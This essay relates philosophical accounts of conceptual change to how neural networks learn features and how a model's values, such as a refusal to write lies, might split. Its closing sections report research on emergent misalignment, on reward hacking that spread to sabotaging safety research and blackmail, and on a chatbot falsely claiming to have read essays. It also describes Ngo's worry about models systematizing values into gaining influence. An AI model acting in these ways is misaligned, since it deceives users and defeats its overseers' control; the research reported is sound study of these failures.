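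Sharon Street has objected that if we accept the causal theorist's answer, there would be no independent standard for deciding whose sense of "good" is better. Timothy Williamson replies in *Good as Usual* (2025) that both communities could still be stating truths that don't depend on anyone's mind. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) accepts this reply but leaves open which of two such concepts a person should act on. For example, a trustee who knows what both words refer to still has to decide how to run the orphanage.

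A new theory of human nature could also divide the concept. Boyd's account requires human goods to form a cluster, and he admits that this is a hypothesis about psychology and society. Suppose psychologists found that close friendship and control over one's own life usually undermine each other. "Good" would then have two candidate referents, like "mass". Field could say that the word in the merchant's instruction had partially referred to both, and that it was neither true nor false that a particular school had carried out the instruction. But the trustees would still have to choose between a dormitory and separate bedrooms.

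## How do concepts divide and merge inside a neural network?

The orphanage's trustees would notice if "good" divided, because they would have to choose between a dormitory and separate bedrooms. Training a neural network never requires such an explicit choice. It adjusts the weights a little at a time, so finding out whether a concept has divided means looking for evidence in the network's activity.

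*Semantic Cognition* (2004), by the psychologists Timothy Rogers and James McClelland, describes a neural network that received the name of a living thing and a relation, such as "canary" and "can", and had to produce the right attributes, such as "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". As training went on, its representations of the living things drew apart in stages. Plants separated from animals first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally one individual kind from another. Psychologists call this pattern progressive differentiation. Lake, Lawrence and Tenenbaum (2016), in *The Emergence of Organizing Structure in Conceptual Representation*, point out that nothing in the network's design favoured a tree of categories.

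### The strongest distinction first

McClelland later helped to explain the pattern mathematically. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) analyzes a deep linear network, whose units only multiply and add. One layer of weights connects the items to hidden units, and another connects the hidden units to the properties.

Suppose the network has to learn about a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each has one property of its own: flying, swimming, bark or petals. (This slightly enlarges an example from Saxe and colleagues.) We can write these facts as a table of ones and zeros, with a column for each item and a row for each property. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, breaks any such table into a sum of simpler patterns called modes. Each mode links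 a group of items with the properties that tend to go with them, and has a strength, s.

The strongest mode here (s = √7 ≈ 2.65) covers what the four things have in common. The next (s = √3 ≈ 1.73) separates animals from plants. Two weaker modes (s = 1) separate bird from fish and tree from flower. The animal–plant mode is stronger than these two because it accounts for more of the table.

If the weights start out very small, the network learns each mode independently of the others. The amount of a mode that it has learned by time t is

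a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

where a₀ is the small amount present at the start and τ is a constant that sets the pace of learning. This is the solution of da/dt = 2a(s − a)/τ, which explains why the curve is S-shaped. Growth is slow while a is near zero, because the adjustments to each layer depend on how strong the other layer already is. It is fastest halfway up, and it stops when a reaches s and no error remains to correct.

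The table shows the results for a₀ = 0.001 and τ = 1. The last column gives the network's answer to whether a salmon can fly, where 1 means yes and 0 means no.

| Time | Animal against plant: share learned | Bird against fish: share learned | "A salmon can fly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% | 0.02 |
| 2 | 37% | 5% | 0.30 |
| 3 | 95% | 29% | 0.34 |
| 4 | 100% | 75% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 100% | 96% | 0.02 |

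At time 3, the network has almost finished learning to tell animals from plants and has barely begun learning to tell birds from fish. A mode of strength s takes roughly (τ/s)·ln(s/a₀) to learn, so doubling s nearly halves the time. A network with only one layer of weights learns every mode at the same rate and would have learned 63% of each by time 1. The order of learning therefore depends on the network's depth as well as on the data.

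For a while, the network wrongly associates salmon with flying, even though its training data includes no flying salmon. It has learned that some animals fly and that the salmon is an animal, but not yet what distinguishes salmon from canaries. Saxe and colleagues compare this with children who say that worms have bones, though nobody has told them so.

They also calculate how far the network extends a new fact. Suppose we teach it that a canary is warm-blooded by changing only the weights for that property. At time 2, it would apply the property to the salmon at 0.94 of the canary's strength and to the oak at 0.57. Once training is complete, the figures would be 0.37 and 0.14. Children also tend to generalize more narrowly as they get older. A label such as "harmful" would spread in the same way, so how far it spread would depend on when the network learned it.

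### How far does this resemble childhood?

Infants seem to distinguish broad categories before narrow ones, and psychologists have described long periods in which children's ideas hardly change, followed by abrupt reorganization. The theory reproduces both patterns, but it is less clear that it describes the kind of conceptual change Carey studied.

The network keeps using the distinction between animals and plants after it learns the finer distinction between birds and fish, just as a child who learns to tell collies from poodles keeps the concept "dog". The theory has no equivalent of the stronger kind of differentiation, in which the parent concept goes out of use, because a mode stays at full strength once the network has learned it.

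The items and properties are also fixed from the beginning. The network can discover which properties go together, but it can't add a property that its designers left out, whereas a child who learns about density acquires a new quantity. The network has no laws or explanations either. Wiser and Carey judged whether the Florentine Academicians had one concept or two by looking at the role it played in their theory of heat. In the linear network, a concept is only a direction along which the items have positions, so there is no theory to examine.

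Lake and colleagues similarly contrast ordinary learning, in which people accumulate correlations and gradually differentiate concepts, with discoveries such as Linnaeus's tree of living things or Mendeleev's periodic table. In their view, a neural network contains any such structure only implicitly, in its weights, and they find it mysterious how that structure could become an explicit discovery. They built a different kind of program, which searches for a graph that links similar things with as few connections as possible. Given 102 features of 33 animals, it found a sensible arrangement without a list of possible shapes, such as trees and rings. But the program only finds an arrangement of the things it is given and never replaces one theory with another, so it doesn't model a change like Copernicus's either.

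Saxe and colleagues say that their model captures very little of how people use such knowledge, and that a linear network can't handle context, causal structure or other people's minds.

### Is the broadest distinction always first?

Later work on language models partly confirms the theory. According to *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025), broader categories of words correspond to larger singular values, and models that predict the next word learn them sooner. In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026), Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on an invented grammar. The grammar's words belonged to four broad classes, with two levels of narrower classes within them. The model's word representations formed the broad classes by training step 24,000, the middle ones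 by step 69,000 and the narrowest by step 134,000. The grammar is tiny and perfectly regular, so the result shows that a network can learn classes in this order, but not that language models usually do.

Other studies seem to show the opposite order. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), models learning a grammar of nested phrases mastered the smallest units first. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) reports that a model learned which words may come next by about step 4,000, and the deeper structure of sentences much later. *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained* (2025) finds that text from a diffusion language model becomes coherent over longer and longer stretches as training goes on. It compares this to how children learn syllables before words and words before phrases.

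These results conflict less than they seem to, because some concern hierarchies of kinds (a canary is a kind of bird) and others concern hierarchies of parts (a syllable is part of a word). In the theory of Saxe and colleagues, a network learns the strongest pattern first. The broadest kind usually produces a stronger pattern than its subdivisions, while a short phrase is easier to predict than the plan of a whole sentence. Under the same theory, a network can learn intermediate categories such as birds, fish and trees before broader ones if they differ from one another sharply enough. This may be why children learn the names of such categories ("bird") before "animal" and "robin", though other explanations are possible.

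### Following features through training

A language model's training data is too complicated for anyone to list its modes. Researchers instead study checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. Many use Pythia, a family of open models with 154 published checkpoints each.

Watching a single unit isn't enough, because it may come to respond to something else. In *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2023) tracked units in networks that classify pictures. For the class "bow tie", some units changed from responding to abstract patterns to responding to hands, necks and faces. More than 70% of the bow-tie pictures showed someone wearing one. Like the system that used snow to identify wolves, this network had learned something useful that wasn't the concept on the label.

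Units also often respond to several unrelated things. To separate these, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the first one's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. An encoder computes which features are active and how strongly, and a decoder gives each feature a direction. Adding up the active directions, weighted by strength, should approximately rebuild the original activity. A penalty for using many features keeps the combination sparse.

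If researchers train a separate autoencoder on each checkpoint, they have to work out which features correspond. This is unreliable, because, as *Learning to Read Out* (2026) notes, even autoencoders that differ only in their random starting points find partly different features. A crosscoder avoids the problem by using one list of features for several versions of a model. It reads all the versions' activity on the same text and produces one set of feature strengths, f₁, f₂ and so on. Each version c has its own decoder, with its own direction dᵢᶜ for feature i. Training minimizes

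Σ_c ‖x_c − x̂_c‖² + Σ_c Σ_i f_i·‖d_i^c‖

where x_c is a version's activity and x̂_c is the crosscoder's reconstruction of it. The first sum penalizes bad reconstructions. The second penalizes long decoder directions for active features, so if a feature is no use in rebuilding an early checkpoint, its direction there shrinks almost to nothing. The length of the direction therefore indicates how strongly each version has the feature. If the length is 0.2 in one checkpoint and 0.8 in a later one, the feature belongs mostly to the later one.

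Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, applied this method to three language models with about a billion weights each, mainly to study how the models make verbs agree with their subjects. The accuracy of one model, from the Pythia family, on a test of agreement rose from near 50%, which is chance, to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training. Its accuracy then levelled off, but its features kept changing. For each feature, Bayazit and colleagues estimated how much worse the model would choose the verb if they switched that feature off, and compared the effect across checkpoints.

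| Feature responds to | Share of effect at 1 billion tokens | At 4 billion | At 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letters "ans", as in "vans" | 53% | 33% | 15% |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 2% | 68% | 30% |
| Nouns made from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0% | 18% | 82% |

Features for particular word fragments gave way to features for grammatical classes. The early features were narrower than the later ones, so this change is not differentiation. But it doesn't refute the theory of progressive differentiation, because features for single tokens may owe little to learning. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) found such features in Pythia models before training, when the weights were still random.

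Bayazit and colleagues also describe features for single languages merging into shared ones in a multilingual model. For example, one feature responded to relative pronouns in Arabic, English, French, Portuguese and Spanish. By the end of training, the languages with Latin scripts shared more of their most important features than they had earlier, and Hindi and Arabic shared fewer.

This is the closest these studies come to coalescence, but it differs from the historical cases. When Galileo gave up Aristotle's distinction between natural and violent (forced) motion, he no longer had any use for it. A multilingual model still has to produce "que" in a French sentence and "that" in an English one, so it must keep the languages apart somewhere. The shared pronoun feature also had about a third of its total effect at the earliest of the three checkpoints, so here the comparison shows a shared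 feature persisting rather than separate features merging.

A crosscoder is poorly suited to showing a concept dividing or merging. Because it produces one set of feature strengths for all checkpoints, each feature responds to the same inputs, in the same proportions, at every checkpoint. Only its overall strength and direction can change. If a model once had a feature for anything heavy and later had one for weight and one for density, the crosscoder would show an old feature fading while two new ones grew. A researcher would have to infer from the examples that the new features came from the old one.

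### Sudden change and early survivors

Ge and colleagues tracked features across 32 training checkpoints of two Pythia models. Most features began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, when their directions turned nearly at right angles to their earlier ones. Afterwards, features mostly persisted and turned slowly. Some appeared abruptly and others gradually. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31, measured on 100 features whose complexity another language model had scored.

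Abrupt change in what a model can do may follow gradual change inside it. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, studied 12 concepts, such as parts of speech and types of name, in two Pythia models. For each concept they trained a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read the concept from the model's activity, and noted which directions it used. They then measured how much of the training pressure on the model fell along those directions, compared with random directions. The first clear peak in this pressure came before the probe's fastest improvement for 11 of the 12 concepts in the smaller model and 9 in the larger. For some concepts the pressure returned after the probe's score had levelled off. We would expect some delay from the equation for a(t), since a mode grows for a long time before its effect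 is large enough to see. But the equation doesn't predict that pressure would return on a pattern the network has already learned.

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, studied which features last through training. They trained separate autoencoders at seven checkpoints of two small Pythia models and matched features that were active on the same tokens. About 50 broad features in each model lasted through most of training, and most of these were already present at step 1,000, when the models could hardly predict anything. By the end, 64% of the active features in the smaller model and 53% in the larger were connected to these early features, often because they responded to a subset of the same text.

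This looks like adding breeds beneath "dog", on a much larger scale. But the surviving features that mattered most to the model's predictions dealt with how text divides into bytes, which is not really a concept in Carey's sense. Broad features are probably also easier to match than narrow ones, because they are active on more of the 20,000 tokens in the comparison. Some of the narrow features that seemed to die may have survived without being matched.

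### Finer features from a larger tool

When researchers train a small autoencoder and a larger one on the same network, the larger one often has several narrow features where the smaller one has a single broad feature. They call this feature splitting. For example, a feature for dogs might be replaced by one for collies and another for poodles. This doesn't mean that the network's concept has split, because the network is the same in both cases. If it represents collies and poodles slightly differently, the small autoencoder will cover both with one feature, while the larger one has room for two.

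An autoencoder can even create a boundary that the network doesn't have. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that the penalty on active features rewards an autoencoder for absorbing a broad feature into a narrower one. Suppose the network represents a dog by adding a "mammal" direction and a "dog" direction, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. If the autoencoder uses a feature for each, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature that points along their sum would reconstruct the dog just as well, with a penalty of √2 ≈ 1.41. The autoencoder would then have a "mammal" feature that is active for cats, whales and horses but not for dogs, even though the network itself would still treat dogs as mammals.

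Testing whether the network's concept has really divided requires comparing the network at two times with the same tool. Crosscoders do this, but they use much the same penalty, so they too may hide a broad feature inside a narrow one. Switching off a feature and watching the model's behaviour, as Bayazit and colleagues approximately did, gives better evidence because it tests whether the network uses the feature at all.

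### Has a network ever had an undifferentiated concept?

None of the checkpoint studies applied the criteria Smith and colleagues used to judge whether children had an undifferentiated concept of weight and density. The studies mostly tracked grammar, which has no pair of concepts that a learner could confuse the way people confuse heat and temperature.

A network that can't yet tell a canary from a salmon doesn't meet the criteria, because it lacks the distinction between birds and fish but hasn't fused two quantities. In theory, a deep linear network could come closer. Suppose it has to learn the weight and density of many blocks, measured in standard deviations from the average, and the two have a correlation of 0.8. One mode covers what weight and density have in common (strength √1.8 ≈ 1.34), and the other covers how they differ (strength √0.2 ≈ 0.45). The network will learn the first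 mode long before the second. In the meantime, it will give an answer of 1 for both the weight and the density of a block with a weight of 2 and a density of 0.

This network never applies one component without the other, as the criteria require. It also doesn't relate either one separately to anything else, because until it learns the second mode, it can predict any further property of a block, such as whether it sinks, only from the mixture. It trivially meets the remaining criterion, that there is no explicit belief about how the two are related, because it has no explicit beliefs.

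The comparison fails when the network learns the second mode. One quantity for what weight and density share and another for how they differ together contain exactly the same information as weight and density, so the network's activity doesn't determine which pair of concepts it has. Black's concepts could be identified because his law for the warming of bodies used heat and temperature separately and had no term for a mixture of the two.

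A language model writes out laws and explanations, so we could in principle examine it as the Florentines were examined. But most of its training text comes from people who already distinguish heat from temperature, so it sees a separate word for each from the start. If an early checkpoint confuses the two, that may only show that it still writes badly. A model trained only on text from the 1750s or earlier would be a fairer test.

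## What does each account predict for a network's values?

There is no well-documented case of a fused concept in a network, but an invented one can at least show where the accounts of conceptual change disagree.

Suppose developers build a language model that helps people write messages, and train it to refuse to write lies. The requests they teach it to refuse are all for false statements that the sender wants others to believe, and the ones they teach it to accept are all for true statements that are honestly meant. The model ends up with one feature for lying, and it refuses whenever that feature is strongly active. Later the developers train it on court records and books about language, with no further lessons in refusing. Two new features replace the old one, the first for false statements and the second for intent to deceive.

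A man selling his car now asks the model to write four sentences for an advertisement:

- An honest mistake: "The car dates from 2018." He believes this, but the registration papers he has pasted in give 2016.
- A true but misleading statement: "I have never had an accident in this car." He bought it last month, after the previous owner crashed it.
- A joke: "It runs on compliments and has won Le Mans twice."
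- A plain lie: "This car has never been in an accident." He has just told the model about the crash.

The new features respond the same way to the mistake and the joke, since both are false and neither is meant to deceive. Only the plain lie activates both features.

### What did the lessons cover?

Kuhn thought that people learn neighbouring kind terms together, so someone who learns "lie" also learns "mistake", "joke", "promise" and "story". On his account, the old feature has no equivalent among the new ones, and the earlier lessons don't determine how the model will treat the mistake, the misleading statement or the joke. Strictly, they don't determine how it will treat the plain lie either, because Kuhn gave the original examples of a kind no special authority after a reclassification. But a sentence that is both false and deceptive is the most likely to keep its old classification.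 His account also predicts that the model's treatment of stories, bluffs and surprise parties should change at the same time, though nobody gave it lessons about them.

According to the causal theory, the value applies to whatever kind of thing the training examples were. They were lies, so the value never covered the mistake or the joke, and it covers the misleading statement only if such statements are lies. But the same examples were also falsehoods, deceptions and things people would be ashamed to have said, much as Kitcher's tiger was also a carnivore and a mammal. If the developers' intentions determine which of these kinds the training was about, the developers can say which one they meant, but only if they had something definite in mind about jokes.

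The causal theory also gives a standard for when the model is wrong, which is different from a prediction of what it will do. Londoners who called XYZ water would have stopped because chemists corrected them. If people who can recognize a lie keep correcting the model, its refusals should come to match actual lies more closely. Without such correction, a causal theorist can call the refusal to write the joke an error, but has no reason to expect the model to avoid that error.

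Field's partial reference gives a firmer prediction, at least for a very simple network. Let F be 1 if a sentence is false and 0 if not, and let D be 1 if it is meant to deceive and 0 if not. The model refuses if its score, a·F + b·D, is above 0.5. Training pushes the score towards 1 for lies and 0 for honest sentences. Each weight changes in proportion to its input, and F and D are equal in every training example, so a and b always change by the same amount. If they start at 0.1 and −0.1, they end at 0.6 and 0.4. The model then refuses the mistake and the joke (0.6) and writes the misleading statement (0.4). If they start the other way round, it does the opposite, but it refuses the plain lie in both cases.

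Models that had the same lessons but different random starting weights would therefore differ on the cases Field calls "neither true nor false". More examples of plain lies wouldn't help, because they leave the gap between a and b at 0.2.

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) describes similar splits in other values. Developers might train a system to be transparent when transparency just means explaining itself clearly. If the system later becomes able to give clear explanations that don't match its internal processing, "transparency" divides into clarity and faithfulness. "Consent" might likewise divide into a user's explicit approval and approval that the system hasn't manipulated. Spizzirri argues that retraining on new human preferences doesn't solve the problem, because people express those preferences in the old vocabulary.

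That is right so long as the labellers see only cases in which the two halves go together, but a few cases in which they don't can change the result. If the labellers in the simple network also approve jokes, a falls to 0 and b rises to 1. The model will then write the honest mistake too, and refuse the misleading statement. By approving jokes, the labellers would have determined what the model does in all four cases, perhaps without noticing that they had affected how it treats misleading statements.

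### How would the change unfold?

Smith and colleagues found that children with a fused idea of weight gave answers that depended on which block they had just held. A model with similarly fused concepts would have a = b = 0.5, so the mistake, the misleading statement and the joke would all score exactly 0.5. A small influence from the rest of the conversation would then determine how the model responds to each. It might refuse the joke after a discussion of insurance fraud and write it after a discussion of comedy. These errors should stop once the two concepts separate.

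Differentiation alone doesn't determine which of the two new concepts the model will still refuse. In the study by Cushman and colleagues, children's judgments of naughtiness came to depend on intent, while their judgments of punishment still depended more on the damage. If refusing resembles judging someone naughty, the model will refuse to write the misleading statement but agree to write the mistake and the joke. This is a guess by analogy, since children hear people excuse accidents every day and the model had no such lessons.

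Coexistence predicts much the same result, except that the errors never stop, because the old feature survives and still determines the answer in some contexts. The old concept influenced Shtulman and Valcarcel's students when they answered quickly. The nearest equivalent for a language model is probably answering without first writing out its reasoning. A model with both concepts might refuse the Le Mans joke when it answers at once and write it when it reasons first.

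McDowell's argument that nobody can detach the description from the evaluation implies a different prediction. Suppose developers find the two new features and edit the model so that only intent to deceive leads to refusal. The model should then make mistakes on unfamiliar cases, as the outsider did with "cruel". It would refuse to help a poker player plan a bluff or a family plan a surprise party, because both involve deceiving someone. To get such cases right, it would need to represent what is objectionable about lying. McDowell's view also suggests that a model trained to stop treating lies as bad would get worse at recognizing new lies, whereas Hare would expect it to recognize them as well as before.

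### Old values as special cases

In *Value systematization*, AI researcher Richard Ngo proposes that an agent may come to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones, much as Newton's mechanics became a special case of general relativity. His clearest human example is utilitarianism, which starts from ordinary moral intuitions and replaces most of them with a concern for welfare. In such a change, the pressure towards simplicity competes with what Ngo calls conservatism, the pressure to keep existing values.

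If the refusal to write lies became a special case of "leave nobody with a false belief", the model would write the joke and refuse the other three sentences. But developers also reward some things by mistake, such as appearing trustworthy without deserving trust. Ngo worries that a model might systematize such values into gaining influence over people. That model would refuse to write anything a buyer could catch. It would refuse the wrong year, which the papers disprove, but it would write the misleading statement, which nobody can fault, and also the plain lie if the crash had left no trace.

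A value can also become narrower. Ngo imagines an AI that values acquiring resources and then trains only in settings where money is the only resource. It may end up valuing money alone. Similarly, if later lessons covered only lies about prices, the model might stop refusing other kinds of lies.

The table collects the predictions. The rows for differentiation and coexistence assume that refusal goes with intent.

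| Account | Honest mistake | Misleading statement | Joke | Plain lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incommensurability | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Probably refuses |
| Causal reference, with continued correction | Writes | Writes, unless it counts as a lie | Writes | Refuses |
| Partial reference | Differs between training runs | Differs between training runs | Differs between training runs | Refuses |
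| Differentiation | Varies with context, then writes | Varies with context, then refuses | Varies with context, then writes | Refuses |
| Coexistence | Writes, with some refusals | Refuses, with some lapses | Writes, with some refusals | Refuses |
| Inseparable evaluation | Writes | Refuses if it is bad in the way lies are | Writes | Refuses |
| Systematization into "leave nobody with a false belief" | Refuses | Refuses | Writes | Refuses |
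| Systematization into gaining influence | Refuses if buyers could tell | Writes | Writes | Refuses only if buyers could tell |

Developers who test only plain lies will learn almost nothing about which row applies to their network. Rane and colleagues recall a similar argument by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. Seeing more rabbits won't tell the linguist whether the word means a rabbit, a stage in a rabbit's life or an undetached part of a rabbit.

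Systematization is also the hardest of these predictions to support with examples. When Ngo wrote, he knew of no clear case in AI systems. He also notes that people feel a strong urge to systematize their morality but hardly any urge to systematize their taste in food, so AI systems may systematize their values much less than moral philosophers do.

### Pleasing ancestors who don't exist

How simple a value is depends on the concepts the agent already uses to understand the world. Ngo remarks that it would be bizarre to value doing what God wants without believing in any gods. But someone can hold this value and later stop believing.

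A woman shares her harvest, keeps her promises, leaves food at the family graves and forbids her daughter to move away. She justifies all of this by saying that it pleases her ancestors, but then becomes convinced that her ancestors no longer exist. She could give up all of these practices. She could continue them exactly as before but stop giving the reason. She could keep a weaker version of the reason and try to live in a way her grandparents would have approved of. Or she could keep most of the practices and change the parts that the belief had distorted, perhaps by letting her daughter move away.

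The last course seems the most sensible, but the ancestors can't help her decide which parts were distorted. She has to rely on something else, such as her concern for her neighbours and her daughter, and she can do so only if those concerns matter to her independently of the ancestors. If she had systematized them completely, so that she cared about her neighbours only for the ancestors' sake, she would have no basis for deciding. Simplifying values therefore has a drawback that Ngo's comparison with physics doesn't show. A person who has reduced her values to one may lose everything she cares about when her picture of the world changes, rather than just one value among many.

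The car seller's model is better off than the woman, since false statements and intentions to deceive both exist. Its remaining problem is that it has more than one possible replacement for its old value. The woman has no replacement for hers, and de Blanc's method for translating goals wouldn't help her because it has no way to drop a value.

### Do a model's words refer?

The causal theory and partial reference apply to the model only if something in it refers. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two ways of producing the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". If ants happened to trace it in the sand, they would not have said anything. If Luke, a student who has read one short and mistaken article, sent it in a text message, he would be making a false claim about Peano, since it was Gödel who proved the result. Luke can refer to Peano,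 even though his only substantive belief about him is wrong, because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

Neither Luke nor a language model trained on the same article has met Peano, so Mandelkern and Linzen think the important question is whether the model belongs to the community. They find the objections unconvincing but don't claim to have a decisive argument. One objection is that a speaker must at least intend to use the word as others do, and they leave open whether a model can have that intention.

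*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that models' words have no meaning, because meaning usually depends on what a speaker intends. Suppose Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, taking it for an animal, when everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Her statement still seems false, so her intention must have fixed what "bat" meant. The paper accepts that a speaker can sometimes borrow another person's meaning, as when Sita repeats a remark about a bat without knowing which kind was meant, but it treats such cases as rare. *Language Models and Externalism* (Ostertag, 2025) challenges the case for reference in a different way, by denying that a word's history generally determines what it refers to. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2024) defends the view that models' words refer but, according to Mandelkern and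 Linzen, holds that the standard theories of reference are too centred on human beings to explain how.

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, agree with Hattiangadi and Schoubye that models probably lack the relevant intentions, but think the models' sentences have ordinary meanings anyway. In their main example, which is close to the present case, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT in 2025 whether it was really reading the essays she had sent as links. It replied that it was reading every word, and it quoted lines she had never written. The reply is false only if its words have their usual meanings. Stone and Stojnić treat whether it was a lie as a separate question about the system.

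This separation seems right, and it makes the debate less important for the model's values than it first appears. Refusal depends on an internal feature, and the model's word "lie" may refer to lies while that feature responds to something else, as the system that learned "wolf" responded to snow. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) reports two conditions that Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière set for an internal state to refer to something. The state must carry information about that thing, and selection must have given it the function of doing so. Training kept the old feature because it picked out plain lies. Falsity and intent to deceive always occurred together, so the feature's function could equally be to track either one. By these conditions, the feature fits Field's account better than the simple causal one.

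A model's words may have less definite meanings than Luke's. Mandelkern and Linzen concede in a note that a model may belong to many speech communities at once, because its training text comes from all of them. A lawyer, a poker player and a parent, for example, don't call all the same things lies.

Researchers remain divided about the wider question. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) point out that models, unlike libraries, can invent names for new things, and take this as some evidence that the models have beliefs and intentions.

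### Theories, communities and awareness

Carey identifies concepts by their role in a theory, so her account needs more than reference. A language model can write down a theory of lying, but that doesn't show that its refusals depend on one. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that models' beliefs are much less stable than those of people or animals, because a change of context easily alters them and models tend to treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a part in it. If so, a model may refuse a joke in one context and write it in another without having a fused concept or an old one that survives. Variation with context is the main sign of both differentiation and coexistence, but it is a weaker sign in a model than in a child.

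The analogy with a community of speakers holds better during training than afterwards. A person who confuses elms with beeches will accept correction from someone who can tell them apart. A model can accept a correction within a conversation, but its weights normally stay the same, so it makes the same mistake with the next user. Human feedback during training does change the weights, and is the closest thing a model has to correction by Putnam's experts.

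The largest difference between people and a network is awareness of the change. The villagers whose rule against driving fast became ambiguous could ask what it was for, and the woman could see that her reason was gone. Kuhn's account and Field's both leave a choice that somebody has to make. A training step only reduces the error in the model's output. It never compares the new features with the old one, so the model goes from one value to another without the choice ever coming up.

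Ngo describes a possible exception. A capable model might reason in writing about how to trade its goals off against each other, and later training might build its conclusions into the weights. Such a model would be more like the woman than like the simple network with two weights, and it could steer the change towards values its developers didn't choose. Ordinarily, only the developers can compare the model before and after the change, and only if they saved a copy of the earlier version.

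## What have experiments on networks shown?

No published study seems to have trained a network to split or redefine a moral concept and then tracked its judgments, as the example of the car seller would require. One of the nearest studies, *CounterMoral* (2026), is a benchmark for editing a model's verdicts on particular acts in four ethical frameworks. It leaves the concepts that describe those acts unchanged. Another, *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), redefines only ordinary words, and only by instruction. When the instruction said that "letter" means mouse, the probability that the model would complete "The cat chased the tiny gray" with "letter" rose from 0% to 59%.

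Researchers already have some of the tools for a direct test. For example, *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines separate measures for a model's intention to deceive and its deceptive behaviour. Most of the evidence so far comes from safety research with other aims. These experiments measure what models write, so any conclusion about concepts is an inference.

### A narrow lesson that spreads

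In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on examples in which it answered coding requests with insecure code that users hadn't asked for and weren't warned about. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues report in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that about 20% of the model's answers to a set of general questions were misaligned, meaning harmful, deceptive or hostile to people. The figure rose to 65% when the questions resembled coding tasks.

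Betley's team also trained models on the same code in conversations where the user gave a legitimate reason for requesting it, such as a security class. These models showed almost no misalignment on the general questions, so the difference must have come from how the rest of the conversation presented the code.

The insecure answers belonged to several kinds at once, like Kitcher's tiger. They were bad code, harm nobody had asked for, and the sort of thing a malicious assistant would write. Fine-tuning changed the model's conduct across the widest of these kinds, as we would expect from Ngo's idea of systematization. But the change happened during a short round of training, and nothing indicates that the model had reasoned about its goals.

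Studies of the networks' internal activity suggest that the wide kind existed before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) finds that fine-tuning on four unrelated kinds of bad data uses the same small set of directions, which are already present in the network. Removing these directions from the network's activity throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could partly predict how a model would answer each question after fine-tuning from its activity on that question before fine-tuning. If these results hold up, emergent misalignment isn't conceptual change in Carey's sense, because the network keeps its old representations and training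 changes which of them is active by default.

There are rival explanations. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares the probabilities that three versions of a model give to a harmful answer, and concludes that fine-tuning wears away earlier safety training, so the original untuned model's behaviour returns. This may be partly right, but it doesn't explain why the same code did so little damage when users had asked for it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds that the effect depends heavily on minor properties of the training data, and finds only limited evidence for a stable internal signature. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that the reported rates change substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold.

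The spread also varies between models. Betley and colleagues reported separately that GPT-4.1, trained to name birds by archaic names, took on a broad nineteenth-century persona. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) notes that they found a much weaker effect in an open-weight model and no significant effect in Qwen3-8B. It uses the modern names of the same birds as harmless data. What a network learns can therefore spread through a word's associations rather than through what the word refers to.

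### Calling the same act permitted

Reward hacking is earning a high score without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before the tests run. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to do this during reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. When the researchers added a sentence to the training prompt saying that hacking was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, the models still hacked, but their broader misalignment fell by 75 to 90%.

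Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the inoculation effect with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong. They combined ten measures of misalignment, including whether the model would blackmail someone or frame a colleague, into one score. Five runs without the added sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Runs with it scored about the same as runs that never learned to hack. Golechha and colleagues also attempted a replication, but found no measurable benefit from inoculation on the models they tested.

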